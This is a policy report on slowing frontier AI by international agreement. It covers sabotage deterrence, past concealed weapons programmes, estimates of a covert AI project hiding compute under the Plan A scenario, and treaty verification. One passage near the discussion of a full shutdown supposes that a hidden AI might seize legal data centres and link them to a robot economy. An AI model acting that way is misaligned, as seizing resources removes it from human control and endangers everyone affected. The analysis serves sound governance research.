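States might also restrain each other without a treaty by threatening to wreck any project that went too far. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

If one state tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, its rivals would first spy on the project and then secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its data centres or power supply, first by hacking and eventually with missiles. Each state would expect this and so would not try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the great powers are already in this position.

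The threat of sabotage raises L, the loss from getting caught. It deters a state only if p, the chance of getting caught, is also high enough, because rivals cannot sabotage a project they do not know about. Jason Ross Arnold made this criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that chips and data centres are poor guides to how advanced a project is, and that a breakthrough might come too quickly for rivals to react. Rivals might also attack a harmless project by mistake. With the 10% false alarm rate in the table above, a government that struck after every alarm would hit an innocent state in four out of ten strikes.

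Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised further doubts in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Nuclear deterrence works because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack and expects a devastating reply. It is much less clear when an AI project becomes intolerable, or whether sabotage would stop it for long. A developer with copies of its model in several places could recover from the loss of one.

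Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence is better than the alternatives. It does have one advantage over a treaty, since no rival has to consent to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* also accepts that states need to see into each other's projects, and recommends both espionage and inspections that would protect secrets. That answers part of Arnold's criticism, but it brings back the conflict between transparency and security, because an inspector who confirms what a data centre is doing also learns where to attack it.

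The threat of sabotage may encourage secrecy. A government that expects an attack on its largest data centres has reason to bury them, scatter them or deny that they exist. Rivals would then find it harder to tell whether the government was keeping a slowdown agreement, even if it was complying.

### Does a small covert project matter?

The best reply to these worries is that a covert project matters only if it is large enough to change the outcome. A few thousand hidden chips might break an agreement without threatening anyone, and other states would probably notice a project big enough to overtake the leading developers. Britain relied on this logic when it accepted the interwar naval treaties without inspections. It knew that spies would miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, but it expected them to notice any large excess.

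The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises with the gain from cheating, which grows with the size of the project. If L stays at 30, a small project worth 1 requires only a 3% chance of detection, a medium project worth 10 requires 25%, and a very large one worth 60 requires 67%. Monitors can therefore miss most small projects and still deter cheating, as long as their chance of detection rises quickly enough with project size.

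This is a strong argument against demanding perfect verification, so secret AI programmes do not by themselves rule out a slowdown. The argument is weaker if a small project can become important later. Better algorithms would let a hidden project do more with the same chips each year, while the agreement held its declared rivals back. A spy might also steal the weights of a frontier model.

Secret violations mattered less with warships than they would with AI. A navy that secretly built an extra battleship gained only that ship, while an agency with a very capable secret model could run as many copies as it had chips for and set some of them to work on training the next model.

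## What happened when states hid programmes from earlier arms agreements?

Governments have hidden large weapons programmes from their treaty partners for years. They have also prepared for weapons that did not exist, and once went to war over such weapons. The best-documented cases involve biological and nuclear weapons.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and at about the same time decided to expand its own programme. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had given up its biological weapons, despite President Nixon's announcement in 1969. This mistaken belief was partly why one of the largest known violations of an arms treaty began.

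In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation with 52 sites. It employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and the defence ministry probably employed another 15,000 at its own laboratories. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of activity at any Biopreparat site. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agents such as plague, anthrax and smallpox.

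Outsiders had a warning in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The United States suspected a violation but could not prove it.

The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. A more senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, followed in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation that year.

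British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991, but Russia never let them into the defence ministry's laboratories. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that officials under Vladimir Putin went back to denying that the programme had been offensive. Even Biopreparat's managers had not known about the highest-level decisions, so defectors could not fully explain why the programme existed or how the army planned to use the weapons.

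### Iraq's nuclear work before 1991

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme for about ten years while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. During that time, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN body, regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put the programme's value at $5 billion to $10 billion and its staff at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Both served on the inspection teams that entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

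Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors already visited. They were there to check declared material, so Iraq could work secretly in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA could have asked for a "special inspection" of those buildings, but never did. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts only two minor uses of this power in about 50 years, and argues that the agency has in effect forfeited it.

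Iraq also enriched uranium by a method nobody was looking for. It used giant electromagnets, as the United States had done in the Manhattan Project, and most experts thought the method too inefficient for anyone to use again. Iraq ordered the iron cores abroad in rough form, to avoid raising suspicion, and finished them at home. Its main plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris, had a 175 MW electrical substation but no air defences or rows of fences.

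During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. An American plane that had been diverted from another mission hit it with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment. The plant's real purpose became clear only after the war, when inspectors examined the wiring and a defector described the project. By then Iraq was perhaps 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

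Iraq kept hiding equipment even after its defeat. In June 1991, inspectors arrived without notice at a military compound. Guards stopped them but let some climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. The inspectors chased and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Four years of inspections later, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, defected. According to an IAEA report, his defection led Iraq to admit to a crash programme it had begun after invading Kuwait.

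The discovery embarrassed the inspectors and led to much stronger rules. From 1997, states could sign an Additional Protocol, which requires them to declare more sites and lets inspectors visit some they have not declared.

### Iran and Syria

Iran was also a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and had been working on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, since the mid-1980s. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. A second plant, under a mountain at Fordow, had room for only about 3,000. The American, British and French leaders announced its existence in September 2009, a few days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for some time.

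Iran argued that it had not yet needed to declare its plants at Natanz or Fordow, because its original rules required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. This defence was reasonable for Natanz but poor for Fordow, because Iran had agreed in 2003 to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them, and the IAEA did not accept that Iran could withdraw from that commitment on its own.

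Years of sanctions and negotiations led to a 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment. In January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took 55,000 pages of secret nuclear records, according to FDD (2019). The United States left the agreement later that year. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), IAEA inspectors later found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, and other states had told them about at least some of those sites. The United States bombed Natanz and Fordow in June 2025.

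Syria, which had made the same treaty commitment, began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. The reactor could have made plutonium for weapons. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs of the inside, and its air force destroyed the reactor that September. Syria quickly cleared the site and put up another building. The IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building had "very likely" been a reactor.

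### Weapons that were not there

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was an American overestimate of Soviet strength. It did not involve cheating, because no treaty limited long-range missiles at the time. American estimates in 1958 allowed for as many as 500 Soviet missiles within a few years. By September 1961, after the first successful spy satellites, the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was four.

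Analysts had few facts and strong reasons to guess high. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* acknowledges that analysts sometimes leaned towards the worst plausible case, because underestimating the threat might lead to defeat. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced some of the highest figures. Satellites could correct these overestimates because missile sites were large, fixed and hard to confuse with anything else.

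The mistake over Iraq did more harm. Inspectors had mapped and dismantled its nuclear programme by the time they left in December 1998, according to an IAEA text published by the Acronym Institute. They returned in late 2002. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, recalls in *The Age of Deception* that they followed up every intelligence lead and found nothing. He reported this to the UN Security Council in January 2003, though he could not yet rule out a programme. The United States and Britain invaded in March. The war and its aftermath killed more than 100,000 people, and no one found the stockpiles or active programmes that had been the main justification for the invasion.

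The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that analysts' assumptions about Iraq had led them to take ambiguous evidence as proof of weapons. American agencies had no human sources reporting on weapons from inside Iraq after 1998. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. For example, the CIA thought that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but experts at the Department of Energy doubted it, and the tubes turned out to be for rockets.

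Britain's Butler review found in 2004 that some of the most important British sources had been unreliable, and that analysts may have overreacted to having badly underestimated Iraq in 1991. The Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the British government had presented its case with more certainty than the intelligence justified.

### How long it took, and who found out

The hidden programmes lasted between about two and 16 years before other governments had decisive evidence or made it public.

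| Programme | Work began | Exposed | Years | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | Defector |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | 1981 | 1991 | 10 | Inspections after a war, and a defector |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs obtained by Israel |
| Fordow | About 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
| Natanz | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | Exiled opposition group |

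The median of six years is a rough guide. The figures for Natanz and Fordow count only from the start of construction, and counting from Iran's first centrifuge research would give 17 years for Natanz. Western agencies also knew about Fordow before 2009. The table leaves out undiscovered programmes, which would make detection look faster than it is.

Published research covers the accuracy of intelligence estimates better than how quickly agencies detect a programme. In an article for Good Authority, political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates of other countries' nuclear progress. He found that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while East and West German ones were wrong about half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. The high success rate may partly reflect easy cases, since most countries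 were not close to building a bomb. On the hard cases, Pentagon advisers concluded in 2014 that the abilities needed to find undeclared facilities were "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*.

Agencies may underestimate the programmes they know least about, but individual officials seem to err in the other direction and be too sure of what they think they know. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. The officials were far too confident and especially prone to believing false things. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

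Insiders exposed most of the hidden programmes, but a human source also contributed to the worst false alarm. A defector code-named Curveball made up the story that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories. German intelligence handled him, and American analysts could not question him directly. Agencies relying on such reports were wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, while inspectors who could enter Iraqi buildings were right. An insider's tip is therefore much more useful if someone can check it on site.

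Inspections limited to declared sites were poor at detecting activity elsewhere. Baker reports that no state has tried to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a declared facility under IAEA safeguards, but that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities. The negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find such facilities. The Additional Protocol has had no known major failure, but it has hardly been seriously tested, because no state is known to have built a secret plant for making nuclear material while bound by it.

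### How far the comparison with AI holds

A large AI project would be easier to spot than a biological laboratory because it needs so much electricity. But analysts can see a site without understanding it, as happened at Tarmiya. The 175 MW substation there could have powered about 160,000 H100 equivalents at OpenAI's ratio of power to computing. Analysts today would probably recognise a data centre of that size, but they could not tell from outside what its chips were doing.

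Monitors also have an advantage with advanced AI chips that they lacked with centrifuges, because only a few factories can make the chips. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative argues that nearly any state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that finding a secret centrifuge programme is enormously difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes chips as much easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. However, millions of these chips are already in use, some of them smuggled.

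Research on better algorithms leaves fewer traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to come up with around half the innovations behind two leading models. Testing an idea at full scale takes far more computing power, but Scher still thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes.

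Fewer people would also know about a secret AI programme. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed about 65,000 people at their height, and the first important defector appeared after 16 years. That is at most about a million person-years of work per defector. At the same rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have about a 0.1% chance of losing one each year. The real chance would be much higher in a country whose researchers can travel freely and easily find work abroad, but the Soviet case is a reason not to assume that someone will talk.

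The biggest difference between these programmes and AI is speed. After ten years of work, Iraq still did not have enough material for one bomb. If AI algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a project that stayed hidden for two years could then do the same work with a ninth of the chips. Reform was also slow. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme, and six years of improvement at that rate would cut the chips needed by a factor of more than 700. States that waited for a scandal before strengthening an AI agreement might be too late.

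*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) distinguishes between states that hide a weapons programme and those that "sprint", building openly and fast because they no longer care whether they are detected. A state with enough chips might do both by finishing a secret training run before anyone could respond.

The five kinds of secret AI programme resemble different cases:

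| AI programme | Closest case | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Secret use of a commercial model | Missile gap | Rivals know the technology exists but may exaggerate how much of it the other side has |
| Commercial model adapted for classified work | Iraq's biological weapons | The state makes modest changes to civilian technology |
| Agency trains its own frontier model | Tarmiya | The site is large and visible, but its purpose is unclear |
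| Undisclosed state direction of a developer | Biopreparat | A civilian organisation does secret work for the state |
| Covert project that breaks an agreement | Fordow | A small hidden site uses skills from a larger programme that others know about |

Secret AI programmes closely resemble Iraq's biological weapons programme because Iraq made those weapons partly with equipment from vaccine plants, as Davis describes. They are less like the missile gap, since observers can count missiles on a launch pad but not the uses of an AI model.

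A government with many chips and no secret project could end up like Iraq in 2003. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons and the related documents in 1991, which left it with little evidence to show inspectors who doubted it. South Africa did better after secretly dismantling its nuclear weapons, even though it had destroyed most of its records. It invited IAEA inspectors, who could measure the remaining uranium and compare it with what the country had produced. A government that closed a secret AI project could let inspectors count its chips, but it could not prove that it had deleted every copy of the model.

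## How large a covert AI project could stay hidden during a slowdown?

The most detailed public estimate of how much computing power a state could hide under a slowdown agreement comes from *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It centres on a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without a deal, superintelligence arrives in about 2030 in the group's scenario.

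The group presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. Its members individually put the chance of it happening at between 3% and 15%, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The group's estimates of what a state could hide therefore assume that both countries have already agreed to an unusually strict deal.

### The deal

Under Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of new AI chips at the few factories that make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them into licensed data centres that both sides' auditors can enter. Each country puts nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Companies must publish their research on algorithms, and a joint body decides which methods are too dangerous to use. Permitted AI ability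 rises in steps until the mid-2030s, then pauses at about the level of the best human experts while researchers work out how to build smarter AI safely. The world's total computing power keeps growing throughout.

### What the group estimates

In the scenario in the group's supplement on covert projects, China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The group estimates with 80% confidence that, if both governments act competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the time the deal starts without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

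Evidence that isn't "unambiguous" can still raise a lot of suspicion. American analysts might know that chips were missing but not where they had gone. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that someone would then have to decide, under great pressure, whether the discrepancy was a bookkeeping error or a sign of cheating.

People quote several other figures from the modelling, and they mean different things:

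| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute | The group's 80% interval for a Chinese diversion |
| 1.5 million H100e | The median size, as a reader reported it |
| 98.5% of existing chips traced | A paraphrase by the blogger Scott Alexander |
| 500,000 H100e | An assumption in one branch of the scenario |
| 200 million H100e worldwide in early 2029 | An assumption in the scenario |

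Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, gave the 98.5% figure in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the group's interval, so it describes a bad case rather than a typical one. When a reader cited the median of 1.5 million, a member of the group replied that the figure did not account for detection. That median would be 0.75% of 200 million H100e, or about 0.4% if the world's compute had doubled again by 2030, when the deal would take full effect.

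The assumption of 200 million H100e looks reasonable. Starting from roughly 50 million in December 2026, the total would have to double each year for two years, which is slower than recent growth. The smaller figure, 500,000, is also plausible as an amount of hardware, since it is below Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

But those smuggled chips were about 3% of the world total at the time. The same share of 200 million H100e would be 6 million, 12 times what the scenario's covert project has. The group's low percentages therefore depend on the United States enforcing chip controls much better than it has so far. However, many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres, where inspectors could find them.

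The interval covers only a Chinese project. An American project might be larger, because the United States would enter the deal with about ten times as much compute as China, and most of the companies that design and rent out the chips are American. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

### How much power it would need

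A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) would have 0.25% of the world's compute in early 2029. If it used H100s, it would need 650 MW, at the usual 130 MW per 100,000 chips. Chips with three more years of efficiency gains would need about 160 MW if efficiency improved by 60% a year, or about 240 MW if it improved by 40%.

| Share of 200 million H100e | Size of project (H100e) | Power with H100s | Power with newer chips |
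|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 260 MW | 60 MW |
| 0.25% | 500,000 | 650 MW | 160 MW |
| 0.75% | 1.5 million | 1,950 MW | 480 MW |
| 1.4% | 2.8 million | 3,640 MW | 890 MW |

A diversion that began a year before the deal would probably collect a mixture of old and new chips, so 500,000 H100e would draw between 160 and 650 MW. China could afford the project, which would cost $15 billion at the price used earlier of $30,000 per H100e for chips and buildings. The cost could fall to about $7 billion if computing power continued to get cheaper at the recent rate.

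### One site or many?

The scenario puts its covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, according to Algorism. This is a clever choice because a dam already has guards, tunnels and heavy electrical equipment, and the project could draw power before it reached the public grid. The river could also carry away the heat, so the site would not need the cooling towers that analysts look for. Adding 160 MW of heat to a river flowing at 1,000 cubic metres per second would warm the water by only about 0.04°C once it had mixed.

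A large factory might also hide the project's power use. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws roughly 800 MW day and night, so a government could shut part of one and use the power for computers. Analysts might then notice that the smelter was producing less metal than expected for the power it received.

Alternatively, the government could split the project into sites below 10 MW, roughly the smallest size that satellites can detect. It would need at least 16 such sites with the newer chips, or 65 with H100s. Better methods for training one model across several data centres are making this more practical, and many research experiments fit in a single site.

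Splitting a covert project across many sites has a disadvantage, because finding one site could expose the whole violation. Suppose a single large site has a 10% chance of discovery each year. Over five years, the chance is 41%. If the government splits the project into 16 sites, each with a 1% chance per year, the five-year chance that at least one is found is 55%. In this example, splitting helps only if each small site is less than about a fifteenth as likely to be found as the large one. Splitting also requires more guards, technicians and deliveries, so more people could talk. A country with good tunnels and few defectors might do better with a single large site, such as one at a dam in a remote valley.

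### How long the chips would last

A covert project would have trouble replacing broken chips, because auditors would be watching the factories. One participant in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario thought that most AI chips fail after about five years. That estimate may be too low, because companies often retire working chips when newer ones are cheaper to run. The project could also stockpile spares and run its chips less intensively.

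A project that started with 500,000 H100e would have about 390,000 left after five years if 5% of its chips failed each year, 295,000 if 10% failed, and 165,000 if 20% failed.

Its share of world compute would fall much faster, because Plan A lets legal data centres keep growing. Figures from the group's supplement imply that world compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. A project that began with 0.25% of the total would have only 0.000025% by 2040, even if none of its chips failed. Its AI would not get weaker, but its rivals would have vastly more computing power for defence, intelligence and industry.

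### Would it really be slow?

In the scenario's covert branch, China's project apparently takes until about 2043 to build AI that outperforms top human experts, and another year to reach superintelligence. A reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies were about to do in one. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power largely determines the pace of progress. Before the deal, about half of the world's computing power, which totalled the equivalent of 200 million H100 chips, would have been used for AI research and development. That is 200 times as much as the covert project had.

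A fairer comparison is with a single leading company. In a reply to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the group wrote that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If the project had 500,000 H100e, a leading laboratory would have had about 15 million. This is plausible, because OpenAI had about 8% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and 8% of 200 million H100e is 16 million.

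The group also estimates that ten times as much compute makes AI-driven research about five times as fast. If this rule works in reverse, a project with 30 times less compute would be about 11 times slower, and would need 11 years to do one year of a leading laboratory's work. The claim of slow progress is therefore consistent with the group's other assumptions, but it is sensitive to them:

| Case | Compute relative to a leading laboratory | Time to do one year of its work |
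|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 30 times less | 11 years |
| 1.5 million H100e, the reported median | 10 times less | 5 years |
| 500,000 H100e with algorithms ten times as efficient | Equivalent to 3 times less | 2 years |
| 6 million H100e, or 3% of world compute | 2.5 times less | 2 years |

These rough calculations assume that the project starts with a copy of the best existing model and that no chips fail. If 5% of chips failed each year, the 500,000 H100e project would take about 14 years instead of 11. At 10% it would take about 21 years, and above roughly 12% it would lose computing power too quickly ever to finish. The larger project of 1.5 million H100e would finish in about seven years even if half its chips failed within five years.

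In the same reply, the group's best guess is that a covert project has about a 10% chance of building AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. It thinks the deal itself has about a 50% chance of collapsing or weakening significantly by then.

### Leaked algorithms

Under Plan A, the covert project would not have to steal most new algorithms, because companies would have to publish them. It could also use the methods the joint body had banned. At the rate cited earlier, about a threefold improvement a year, published research would make the project's chips ten times as effective in about two years.

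The group says that algorithms spread to covert projects but chips do not, which is a major reason why Plan A slows research on algorithms and lets legal computing power grow instead. Research would slow because companies would have little reason to pay for discoveries that competitors could immediately copy, and because regulators would restrict it. According to a participant in the discussion, Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

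Another participant imagined an Indian company publishing a vague account of a harmless-looking improvement. By the time American regulators understood it, several other companies would have copied it. The participant doubted that regulation could slow progress on algorithms by more than half. Even if algorithms improved by only 26% a year, they would become ten times as efficient over a decade, so regulators would have to keep improvement well below that rate.

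### A more efficient way to learn

Some readers worried more about a breakthrough that would let a computer learn as efficiently as a person than about steady improvement. By one common estimate, a human brain performs about as many operations per second as one H100. If somebody found a method that made equally good use of that computing power, a hidden project with 500,000 H100e could run roughly half a million artificial researchers around the clock.

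The group replied that sudden breakthroughs that need much less compute than the leading systems have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. The group would worry more if it saw a reason why Plan A would lead to much more effort on the search.

The historical record is only moderately reassuring. Plan A would have millions or billions of expert-level AI systems studying how to make AI safe, and the group accepts that these systems probably could not solve the problem without also making some progress on algorithms. A decade of work on that scale might produce a discovery that human researchers had missed.

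One reader wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as they do with work on nuclear weapons. Another pointed out that the American and Chinese governments, the two parties best able to run a covert project, would then both know about any breakthrough. Restricting publication could keep a breakthrough from criminals and small states without making the slowdown deal more stable.

An unexpected kind of hardware could cause a similar problem, because counting Nvidia and Huawei chips would not help much if a state could build something better in a different kind of factory. In a speculative prediction, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog said that computers based on analogue physics would start to become practical between 2030 and 2035 and would eventually be at least a million times as efficient as today's.

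### Starting late, or stopping completely

The estimates also depend on when the deal begins, which in the scenario is about a year before AI can fully automate programming. The group says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal started after that point, because AI systems would already be speeding up research and the project would have less left to do. A covert project working 11 times slower than a leading laboratory would need 11 years to finish what the laboratory could do in one year, and less than three years to finish what it could do in three months.

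If the deal started earlier, a covert project would have further to go, which the group thinks would make Plan A even safer. But governments may not be alarmed enough to sign until AI is already accelerating its own development.

Some people would prefer a complete shutdown, with governments destroying chips and the machines that make them. The AI Futures Project takes its own version of a shutdown, Plan S, seriously. One of its concerns is that about 100,000 hidden chips would provide little strategic advantage under Plan A but might matter if almost nobody else had powerful computers. Over ten years, a hidden team might improve its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold while everyone else made no progress.

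The participant who proposed destroying the supply chain was less worried. They thought intelligence agencies would have a better than 70% chance of finding such a project, and that other countries would bomb it. If the hidden AI designed weapons or robots, its government would still need to build factories, which would stand out in a world without much advanced computing. A hidden AI would have more resources under Plan A, because it could try to seize some of the huge legal data centres and connect them to an economy already full of robots.

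Another participant argued that the number of hidden chips would fall during a long shutdown, because chips would wear out, owners would sell them to buy-back schemes, and each change of leadership would give someone new a chance to reveal them. Both arguments are reasonable, and the group says it is not obvious which kind of slowdown would be more vulnerable.

### Would a government try it?

The scenario puts a covert project's chance of success at less than 10% and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. By the earlier calculation of when cheating is worthwhile, a 10% chance would justify an attempt if the gain from success was more than nine times the loss from exposure, or about 4.5 times if half of the failures stayed secret. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage might value success that highly.

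A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog suggested that China could benefit even from a covert project that never succeeded, because the deal would still slow the United States and the project would give China an extra chance of winning with no downside. This is partly right, but if the United States discovered the project, the deal might collapse and American companies would start racing again, which China had signed the deal to prevent.

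### Idle computing power if the deal collapses

Plan A protects against small covert projects mainly by letting legal computing power grow a lot, but this leaves the world with enormous data centres that governments could use to race towards superintelligence if the deal failed. Tom Davidson compares these data centres to dry tinder in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*.

Davidson uses the group's own rule that ten times as much compute makes progress five times as fast. With a hundred times as much compute in 2033, a burst of AI-driven research would be 25 times as fast, making a year's progress in about two weeks. With 10,000 times as much by 2040, it would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* replied that some experiments take a week however many chips are available, so nobody could compress a year's progress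 into a day. This weakens Davidson's most extreme figure, but a year's progress in two or three months would still leave other governments little time to react.

A covert project would be more dangerous in these conditions than its own chips alone would make it, because it could develop banned methods on a small scale and then use them in a captured or converted legal data centre. In 2033, 1% of the world's compute would equal all the compute that existed when the deal began.

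Plan A tries to prevent this by making each country's data centres easy for the other to destroy. Forethought doubts that the threat is credible, because a government would have to detect the violation within days and then accept the loss of its own data centres, and perhaps of most factories and robots in both countries. The violator might already have copied its models elsewhere. Davidson suggests starting instead by freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. That would leave less idle computing power, but it would help covert projects, because better algorithms are easier to steal than chips.

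Plan A's growing legal compute makes sense if hidden projects are the main threat, while a freeze on chips makes more sense if the deal is likely to fail. The group's own estimates put the danger of the deal failing at about five times as likely as the danger from hidden projects, although a deal could also weaken without starting a race. Davidson favours starting with the freeze because governments could add chips later if needed, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

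## Could a slowdown agreement be verified at military and intelligence sites?

Under a slowdown agreement, inspectors would have to find any undeclared data centres and check what the chips were doing at declared sites whose work was classified. Arms inspectors have decades of experience searching for hidden sites, but nobody is known to have checked what a rival's secret data centre was computing.

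*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public treaty text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for a model it released in December 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Each government has 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and put it in a monitored facility. The draft makes no exception for armies or intelligence agencies.

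### Finding undeclared sites

Chip tracking would come first, because it limits how many undeclared chips there are to find. Under the draft, inspectors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and governments give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. For chips already sold, inspectors compare sales records with what governments declare. Scher and colleagues expect even classified programmes to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. If the records showed 300,000 chips and a government declared 280,000, inspectors would know that 20,000 were missing but not where they were.

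Each side would then search with its own satellites, intercepts and other remote sensing, which treaties call "national technical means". The draft forbids governments from interfering with this surveillance or deliberately hiding things from it. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, in case one had been converted into a data centre. Whistleblowers and interviews with engineers, suppliers and cooling technicians could narrow the search further.

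A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects, whether or not its owner has declared it. The draft gives the host 24 hours to let inspectors in. Until then, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, which would make it hard to drive equipment out the back, as Iraq did in 1991. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers, too many to remove unnoticed in a day. But staff could delete the software in minutes, so inspectors might find the chips without learning how they had been used.

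The draft borrows this idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. The draft requires both the United States and China to agree, so either could veto an inspection of its own secret site. A veto would look suspicious, and the draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military action, but inspectors still couldn't enter the building. The convention's rule is stronger on paper, but Scher notes that no state has ever used it.

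Scher and colleagues used judgement rather than test results to rate how well different tools would let one country check another's compliance at sites of different sizes.

| Tool | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and supply records | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Inspections | Good | Good | Good | Good | Partial |
| Satellites and aircraft | Good | Good | Partial | None | None |
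| Electricity monitoring | Good | Good | None | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Interviews and human sources | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The rating for whistleblowers seems too high for small sites. A dozen people could run a laboratory with 100 chips, and the much larger Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 16 years before its first important defection. Inspections work at small sites only if somebody already knows where to look.

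In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements, including this draft. On-site inspectors and a register of chip locations each appear in seven of them. Challenge inspections, tracking of chip production and the use of satellites each appear in six. Only five proposals would protect whistleblowers, and two include no method of finding hidden sites. The proposals concentrate on monitoring data centres that inspectors already know about.

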